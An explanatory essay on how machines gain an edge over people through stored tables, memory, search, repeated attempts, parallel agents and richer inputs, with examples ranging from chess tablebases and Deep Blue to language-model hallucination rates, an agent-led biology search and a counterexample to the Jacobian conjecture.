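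A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and nobody has a complete table for even eight, with which there are almost a hundred times as many positions as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table that Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put online in 2025. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn stand in each other's way, so neither can cross the board without a capture. These make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. The files were so large that the two men sent them across the Atlantic on three hard drives. De Man has since written a program that could in principle build the full set on ordinary hardware, but in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, which he posted as syzygy, he says he does not expect anyone to do so before the end of 2030.

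A tablebase plays the positions it covers far better than any human player. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. Chess writers believed from 1851 that a knight could draw against two bishops, but tablebases showed that the bishops generally win. In one position from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one bishop move kept the draw. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and anyone can now look it up on the Lichess website.

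The program that uses the table only has to list the legal moves, convert each resulting position into a location in the file, read the number stored there and pick the move with the best number. It needs the rules of chess, but no explanation of why a position is good. The chess writer Tim Krabbé observed that a grandmaster understands the moves of the longest wins no better than a beginner does.

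The program also cannot adjust to anything its makers left out. Tablebases assume that castling, a special move of king and rook, is no longer possible. Erik Pogosyants composed a puzzle whose solution ends in checkmate by castling, and a tablebase found a different win but missed the intended one. The table would need new entries to account for castling, while a person who had forgotten about it would need only a reminder.

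### The table and the booklet

People solve the Rubik's cube with methods that fit in a short booklet, rather than by looking up answers in a complete table. These methods take about 50 moves; with the table, they would need at most 20. According to Griffiths, solvers memorize between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences of turns, each for a particular stage, and set themselves intermediate goals such as completing one side.

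The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. Even at one byte each, a complete table would take 43 million terabytes, more than two million times the size of the seven-piece chess table. Griffiths's table is therefore somewhat idealized. The researchers who proved the 20-move limit in 2010 worked through the arrangements in batches and did not keep a shortest solution for every one, and practical cube-solving programs combine smaller tables with search.

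A few hundred sequences can replace all those entries because each one works on an enormous number of arrangements. A sequence that swaps two corners does so however the rest of the cube is arranged. The sequences in the booklet rely on this regularity, whereas a plain table needs a separate entry for every position. The solver with the table therefore uses fewer moves, but the person has much less to remember.

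### A machine that converses from a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined the same trick applied to conversation. His target was a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that view, intelligence (in the sense of having thought or reason at all) is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. Block's argument runs as follows:

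1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. The team might write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A simple machine could hold the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's answer, it finds one that matches everything so far, and continues in this way. It can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type.
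4. The machine has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers thought of every reply.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system arrives at its replies.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the machine has no intelligence. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He supports this with the example of a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves into the other game. Once we know his method, we can no longer treat his results as evidence of his own ability.

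Block argues that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents did much to produce it. He therefore doesn't think that every program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. But if the table machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers wrote that pun in reply to that very conversation.

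*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. That is hard to reconcile with the set-up, in which the machine's replies are as sensible as a person's for the whole hour.

### Why nobody could build it

Block calculated that the table would be impossibly large. He took an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and arbitrarily supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe could store a whole conversation, only one in 10¹⁴²⁰ of the versions would fit.

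Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He also thinks a smaller version might do surprisingly well. It could use a vocabulary of 850 words, and it would not have to be perfect, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. But he admits that such reductions only delay the explosion in size.

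*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's answer that Turing wasn't offering a definition. In their view, he needed to claim only that in the actual world, where no such table can exist, a machine that does well in his test thinks. This seems right for real machines. Block's example refutes a definition, but it gives no reason to suspect that a real program that converses well for an hour is a table of conversations.

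A program that fits on real hardware must produce nearly all its replies from something much smaller than a list of them. David Dowe and Alan Hájek therefore proposed adding to the Turing test a requirement that the program be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world. How much understanding this guarantees depends on how much compression it takes. Lichess compresses its chess tables with ordinary software, and nobody would say this adds any understanding of chess. But ordinary software could not compress 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations to anywhere near the size of a disk. A program could do that only by using regularities in language and in what people talk about, much as the cube-solver's booklet uses regularities in the cube. Using such regularities to answer new questions is at least a large part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding.

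McDermott disputes the toaster verdict by imagining that scientists have a working computer model of a human mind. Another program could run the model on every possible hour of questions, store its replies in a table and then delete the model. Nobody would have written the replies by hand. The table would also record the model's pauses, such as a longer one before dividing 40,803 by 203 than before adding 347 and 702. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimized version of the model, and that anyone who thinks the model has a mind should think the table has one too, though with a shorter lifespan.

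That partly weakens Block's remark about the programmers, because the thinking behind the replies could be a machine's. But all of that thinking would have happened before the conversation began. Like the table of cube solutions, McDermott's table stores the results of computation done in advance, and it has the same limit. It contains no replies for after the hour ends, although the model could have continued the conversation.

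### Ayumu and the numerals

Block pointed out that a person with a photographic memory could do what his machine does by memorizing lines that brilliant philosophers had written. For a time, a young chimpanzee seemed to have roughly that kind of memory.

In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The main comparison used five numerals, shown for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Ayumu got about 80% of the sequences right at all three durations. University students did about as well at 650 milliseconds, but fell to about 40% at 210. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's ability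 to eidetic imagery, the detailed visual memory that some children seem to have.

Ayumu had long practised a version of the task without time pressure, and the students had not. In *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice* (2009), Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave people extended practice, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. In *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* (2010), Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students, who then clearly outperformed Ayumu.

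The original gap therefore came largely from experience, although it looked like a difference in memory. Some doubt remains about how the species compare. The results from a couple of trained students show what people can do, but not what most would do, and Ayumu was the best of the chimpanzees tested. The students had also used numerals since childhood, while Ayumu had to learn them in the laboratory. These doubts don't support the claim that his memory was better than a human's. When only one side has practised, people can easily mistake the effect of practice for better memory.

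### What language models store

A few weeks of practice would not let a person match a large language model's memory. Training on text stores a great many facts in the model's weights, covering more subjects than anyone could study. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions about business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of them correctly. A specialist might beat it in one of these fields, but it is hard to imagine one person beating it in all of them.

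A model also has a working text, usually called its context window, that holds the current conversation and any documents the user has supplied. The model can consult this text directly while it writes. GPT-6 Astra's window holds a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. No person can remember that much text word for word after one reading. But the model may not make good use of everything in its window, and Artificial Analysis' own test of reasoning over long documents uses at most 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the window's capacity.

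Retrieval extends this memory. Software around the model searches the web or a collection of documents and copies what it finds into the working text. The model can then use a paper that it never learned in training, or learned too poorly to reproduce.

A machine can also seem to have discovered a result that it only retrieved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. Bloom's site listed a problem as open when he knew of no paper that solved it, which meant only that he hadn't seen a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he didn't know about.

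The solutions were real, and finding them was useful. A paper can solve one of these problems in passing, in different terminology and without mentioning Erdős, so a keyword search may miss it. Recognizing that an old theorem answers a given question also takes some mathematical competence. But human mathematicians had written the proofs, some of them decades earlier, even though the announcement credited GPT-5 with proving the results. GPT-5's advantage over Bloom was that it could search and recognize more of the literature.

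### How often models guess

A chess tablebase has no entry for a position outside its range, so the program can detect that the answer is missing. A language model has no such list of the facts it has stored. It produces a likely continuation whether or not its training included the relevant fact. If the fact was missing, the result is a plausible error unless the model has learned to detect the gap.

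Artificial Analysis measures this with its "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and admissions that it doesn't know. The test doesn't separate guesses from false beliefs, so some of the wrong answers may not be guesses.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a little arithmetic, the published figures show what the rates mean for a user. In this table, "about" marks the numbers that come from such a calculation:

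| Model (effort setting) | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

In this group, the models that answer more questions correctly also guess more. Fable 5.2 gives by far the most right answers, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it is more likely to give a false one than to decline. Argon's answers are more reliable, but it gives far fewer of them. The pattern doesn't always hold, because how often a model guesses also depends on how its developers trained it and how they run it. At medium effort, Carbon's rate drops to 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%.

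The rates also rise and fall between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the rate was back up to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), even though only Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

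Over a longer period, the balance of right and wrong answers has improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones when the test appeared in late 2025. The best net score then was 13. Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. Still, a model that stores more facts than any person but gives a false answer to one question in eight is a poor substitute for a reference book unless someone checks its answers. Retrieval helps because it gives the user a document to check them against.

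### Recall and derivation

Addition shows how recalling an answer differs from working it out. A program could look up 347 + 702 in a table of all the sums of two numbers below 1,000, which has a million entries. Another program could store only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Both rely on memory to get 1,049, but the second can also add numbers in the billions, while the first can't add 1,000 + 1 because that sum isn't in its table.

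A system recalls an answer if it only has to find one that was stored before the question arrived. It derives an answer if it builds one from stored parts, using steps that would also work on questions with no stored answer. The same system can do both, as when a student knows one proof by heart and works out the next. A language model may also do both, and its printed proof looks the same either way. New or altered problems can help to tell recall from derivation, since they have no stored answer to find.

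The boundary between looking up an answer and computing it is not sharp. If someone deletes a single entry from a chess tablebase, the program can recompute it by trying every legal move, looking up the resulting positions and taking the best result. If the neighbouring entries are missing too, it has to look two moves ahead, then three as more entries go missing. With enough of the table gone, it searches for its moves like any other chess program, and how well it plays depends on how many positions it can examine.

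## More and faster computation

A chess program without a table has to work out its moves during the game. Deep Blue's builders at IBM, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in 2002 that it examined an average of about 126 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. IBM estimated that Kasparov examined about three. A lead of 42 million to one can come from several different advantages, which don't all help with the same problems.

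### Speed, depth and parallelism

A faster machine takes the same steps in less time. A machine can also take more steps in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Or it can work in parallel, making many attempts or handling many parts of a problem at once.

A thousand people with copies of the same combination lock can test a thousand combinations in the time one person needs to test one. But they can't finish a long division a thousand times faster, because each digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the previous step. Completing more of these dependent steps in a limited time requires calculating each one faster.

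A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor takes billions of steps. The brain partly makes up for this by having about 86 billion neurons that work in parallel. A person can name a familiar object in about half a second, and the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out in the 1980s that this leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in sequence. To think in greater depth, a person has to take longer and keep the intermediate results in mind or on paper. Several people can divide a problem among them, but telling one another what they have found takes time.

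Computers also lose some of their potential speed when they divide a problem among many processors. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, each able to examine at least two million positions a second. Together they could have examined about a billion a second, but they averaged an eighth of that because splitting one search among so many chips left many idle at any moment.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

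Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black has one reply that leaves White slightly ahead and another that leaves White far behind. Black will choose the latter, so White should treat the first move as bad. If every reply to the second move leaves the game level, White should play the second move. A chess program applies this reasoning to a whole tree of moves and replies. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

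The program can skip most of the tree. Once it knows that one move guarantees at least a level game, it can reject another move as soon as it finds a reply that would leave it worse off, without examining the remaining replies. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, positions, which would take Deep Blue some 850 years to examine. If the program always examined the best moves first, skipping would cut the number to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in half a minute. No program orders its moves that well, but in three minutes Deep Blue typically looked about six moves ahead for each side, and it followed forcing lines, such as series of checks, much further.

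Even with this shortcut, looking one half-move further (one more move by one player) takes about six times as much work. A player who is 42 million times faster can therefore look only about ten half-moves further, if both players search in the same way. Kasparov searched differently, dismissing most moves at a glance and examining a few positions that could follow from the rest.

Deep Blue's chips scored the position at the end of each branch by adding up the values of about 8,000 features, such as king safety and rook placement. Its builders and the grandmasters who advised them, chiefly Joel Benjamin, defined these features and set most of the values by hand. Deep Blue evaluated each position much more crudely than Kasparov did, but it evaluated billions of positions that he never considered.

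Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. Before the rematch in May 1997, IBM roughly doubled the search speed, but it also raised the number of features used to evaluate positions from about 6,400 to 8,000, so the different result can't be credited to faster computation alone. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. That margin is too narrow over six games to show who was the stronger player.

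Search on this scale also changes how play looks. People break a game into subgoals, such as winning a weak pawn, and Griffiths argues that they need to because they have so little computation. A player with enough computation could plan to the end of the game. Go experts have called some moves by AI systems alien because they could find no goal behind them. The only reason for such a move may be a small expected advantage many steps later.

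### Preparation and deliberation

A chess player can find a good move by knowing it or by working it out. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, called these preparation and deliberation in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He plotted one against the other and drew curves through the combinations that give equal performance. A grandmaster is near one end of such a curve, searching very little but recognizing perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, according to a 1973 estimate by Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin. The chess computer Deep Blue was near the other end, with far more search and less stored knowledge.

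Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra computation in training can replace search during play. The experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method of self-play, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, Jones also varied how many positions a program could examine before each move. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

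A program is trained once but searches at every move, so the best balance between training and search depends on how much it will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computation and search takes 15 units a move. Training with 10,000 units instead would reduce search to one unit a move. The extra 9,000 units of training save 14 units a move, so the program uses less computation overall after about 640 moves.

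Jones was surprised that search and training could replace each other so easily. Jones had expected search to improve a program with much less computation, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

A program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds are the same when two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. Perhaps each program in effect had a pool of strategies as large as its computation allowed, and the one with the best strategy won. Jones considers the similarity a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

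Strength also rose smoothly with computation, with no jump to suggest a sudden insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions similar gains from training computation in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, but all these games have simple rules.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, moved almost all the deliberation into training. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish search for 50 milliseconds to score each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken one copy of Stockfish more than 24 years to produce. They then trained a network to predict the scores. To play, the network rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

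In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing answers, since it also solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training. Its play did involve some search. When the network rated all of its top five moves as almost certain wins, it tended to switch between winning plans, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the win and choose among those moves.

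Search still makes a program much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between programs that included two self-taught networks, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish, which supplied its training scores | 2299 | 2711 |

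The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess rating against people. By the usual formula, a player with a 400-point lead scores about 91% against the weaker player, so each program with search should beat its counterpart without search nearly every time. In the first two rows, both columns use the same network and differ only in search.

Ruoss and colleagues' network had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Part of the difference may arise because people and programs on Lichess rarely play one another, which makes their ratings hard to compare. People also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and give the network more chances to go wrong. But a chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes, as one would expect from a player that never checks its opponent's reply, and programs probably punish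 such mistakes more reliably than people do.

Even without search, the network performs on the order of a trillion arithmetic operations per move, because it has 270 million weights and about 30 legal moves to rate. Many of these operations have to happen in sequence, because the network passes its input through one layer after another. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks that had about the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. A network with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles and one with 16 solved 81.3%, but going to 32 layers brought no further gain. The deeper networks may carry out something like a short search internally, though nobody has shown that they do.

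Programs can play chess at grandmaster level with very different amounts of search. Deep Blue searched billions of positions per move, while Ruoss and colleagues' network looks no further ahead than the moves it rates and still beats strong players. The network's advantage over people comes mostly from experience, though another program's search produced that experience.

### A hundred tries at one percent

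Chess has an opponent who replies. In many other problems a machine can simply try again. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
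| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A system that fails 99 times out of 100 will probably succeed at least once in 100 tries, and almost certainly in 1,000. Someone who sees only the successful try may think the system is much more capable than it is. A mathematician who needs a week for each attempt would take almost two years to make a hundred attempts, while a company can run a hundred copies of a program in an afternoon.

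The successful try is useful only if someone can identify it. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do this automatically. Without such a check, the user has a hundred answers, about one of them right, and choosing at random brings the chance of success back to 1%. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either if the system makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

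When right answers are rare, even a fairly good checker may accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 tries, it would accept about 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would have only a 17% chance of being right. More tries wouldn't change that percentage. For accepted answers to be 90% reliable, the checker could accept no more than about one in 900 wrong answers.

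The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. But copies of the same model have the same training, so they fail on many of the same problems. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per try on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 1%, but after 100 tries at each problem it will have solved only about 43% of the set. More tries can never take it past 50%, because it can't solve the other half.

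### About 950 agents and a pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a biology search in which parallel work seemed to help. Databases of DNA and proteins have grown too large for people to examine in full. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these databases double in size every four years. Conventional programs can sort all this material, but only by features that someone specified beforehand. An expert looking at the raw sequences can notice features that nobody specified, but no expert can look at billions of them.

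Yoon and colleagues, all at Anthropic, used agents running a version of Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The agents examined 3,564 families of proteins that might work together with the enzymes and filed 19 reports for human reviewers.

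The search took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about five working years to read that many tokens of ordinary English. The sessions probably didn't all run at once, since some tasks arose from earlier ones.

One agent made the main discovery during a side investigation. While reading the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. The agent reached the right stretch of DNA because there were many agents searching, but it also had to recognize that the stretch was odd.

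Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the result to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared some of them with Claude while using it for code and drafts.

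Mestre at first worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he thinks it more plausible that people contributed much more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

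Anthropic's own documents partly support both sides. Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report describes two phases. The first ran without human intervention and ended with the agents' reports. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. The authors had also chosen reverse transcriptases at the start, which ruled out most of the database. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

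If Mestre's unpublished work does describe the same repeats, a small group of people noticed them without superhuman insight. The agents' advantage was that they could look in so many places in a day. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two sets of findings.

Other biologists doubt that noticing the pattern was the hard part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The search had no automatic check for what a cluster does. Yoon and colleagues found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs during infection, but as of October nobody knew the system's function.

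### A counterexample too rare to find by chance

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. This result is much easier to check. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

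The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a point's coordinates into new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens or folds space near any point, so points close together always land in different places. The conjecture was that no two points, however far apart, could then land in the same place. With one coordinate this is easy to prove, because a graph with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line and never returns to the same height.

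Fable's map takes the point (x, y, z) to three new coordinates:

first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone comfortable with fractions can check those three values in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in a proof checker on the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and still open in two.

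So the problem had a perfect checker, which repeated attempts require. But according to Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), brute force is highly unlikely to find such a map. For the determinant of a general map of this degree to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients would all have to be zero. The map's three polynomials, each of degree seven in three variables, have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

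Blind guessing would be hopeless. If each of the 360 coefficients is a whole number from −12 to 12, there are 25³⁶⁰, or about 10⁵⁰³, possible maps. Some of these are other counterexamples, since a change of variables turns one into another, but almost certainly far too few to make guessing practical. Knowing which terms to use would leave about 2 × 10²² possibilities, because Fable's map has only 16 terms when written out in full. A computer that tested a billion combinations a second would still need more than 700,000 years to try them all. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, showed that a few simple properties account for the choice of terms, but could not explain the coefficients.

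Tao's post explains much more of the map with an idea from school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied together to make the quadratic. So three different pairs give the same product, just as Fable's map sends three points to one.

After a suitable rescaling, a small change in a pair always changes the product, so nearby pairs never have the same product. The pairs form a curved space with too many dimensions, but one three-dimensional slice of it is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao says he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for this equivalence.

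Someone who started from this idea would have very little left to search. But mathematicians worked out the explanation after they had seen the map, and Fable may have found the map another way. SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, complains that nobody has published the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts Fable made or which ideas it tried. If each attempt had one chance in a thousand, 3,000 attempts would have had a 95% chance of at least one success. Parallel computation could then have been essential to the result, but it would not explain why the chance was one in a thousand when guessing coefficients has practically no chance at all. That difference has to come from what the model had learned about mathematics and how well it used that knowledge.

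Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". We can't tell from the map alone whether Fable had such a story, but the result shows that a machine can solve a famous problem whose answer is far too rare to find by brute force.

### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

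In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. His example of a speed superintelligence is an exact computer model of a human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and do a working year of thinking in about 12 minutes.

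Some critics reply that a system like this would think human thoughts, with human blind spots, and only finish sooner. They argue that more speed and memory let a system apply its ways of thinking to more problems but don't give it new ways of thinking, much as a calculator doesn't understand numbers better than a person with a pencil. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

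The critics are right about any single short task, but their argument relies on what a mind could do with unlimited time, and almost everyone is equal by that standard. A patient beginner who knew Deep Blue's rules could work out its moves on paper. At one position a second, without a break, a move that took Deep Blue three minutes would take the beginner about 700 years, and nobody would call the beginner a world-class chess player. We judge people's intelligence partly by what they can work out in the time they have, and most intelligence tests have time limits.

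Some critics also hold that an expert can explain any intelligent result to a motivated learner, so no machine could have thoughts beyond human reach. Deep Blue's reason for a move was a tree of billions of positions. A person could follow any branch of it, but nobody lives long enough to follow them all. Whether the reason is therefore beyond human understanding, or just too long to go through, depends partly on what "understanding" means.

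Speed also has lasting effects, because a fast system can use its extra time to learn and so change how it thinks. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating a champion program in hours. Ruoss and colleagues' network judges chess positions well without searching ahead because it learned from Stockfish's searches of billions of positions. Bostrom argues that a speed superintelligence could eventually build a quality superintelligence, so the two might achieve the same things.

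This requires a mind that can turn extra time into better ideas. Vinge's dog presumably can't do that, but people can. Mathematicians today solve problems that nobody could have stated a thousand years ago, though human brains have hardly changed. A machine can do it only if extra computation makes each attempt better, rather than just adding more attempts. In Jones's experiments, using computation for training improved a program's judgment, so it needed less search.

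Much of the information a fast mind would want also can't be obtained any faster. Anthropic's agents finished their search in less than a day, but human scientists still had to do the laboratory work, and faster computation doesn't make bacteria grow more quickly.

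## Better senses and more precise action

A poker player who can see everyone's cards will beat a much better player who can't. A machine has an input advantage when it receives information that a person lacks or can get only with some effort, such as a mouse click or a moment of attention. Many machines have an input advantage, though few have one as complete as the poker player's.

A machine can also extract more from the same information. A radiologist may notice a tumour that a first-year medical student misses on the same X-ray, because the radiologist has more training. When a machine beats people in this way, its advantage comes from experience or computation, even if it looks like better eyesight. Limiting the machine to the information that people get would remove any advantage from better senses, but not this one.

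In practice it is hard to give a person and a machine exactly the same information. Canaan and colleagues point out that the human eye has a blind spot and sees poorly at the edges of its view, so a person and a camera facing the same screen don't take in the same picture.

### What OpenAI Five could see and do

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 champions, received the state of every visible unit as numbers instead of seeing a screen. A human player has to click and move the view to find the same information. Berner and colleagues made sure the numbers contained nothing a human player couldn't find out, and they left out a few small details that humans can see. The system's advantage was that it got everything at once without using any actions to get it, whereas a player who clicks on an enemy during a fight to check its health can't use that click to attack.

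The numbers also included the distance from the system's own character to every other unit. The system could easily use these to tell whether an enemy was within range of a spell, which a person has to judge by eye. Canaan and colleagues note that a program would be more accurate at this even if it had to work from the picture on the screen. So if OpenAI Five had been shown the screen instead, it would no longer have been given this information directly, but it would still have measured distances more accurately than a person.

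OpenAI didn't use the screen because it wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed for training. Berner and colleagues don't believe that the difference in input significantly biased the comparison with people. This is hard to check, because OpenAI Five never played from the screen.

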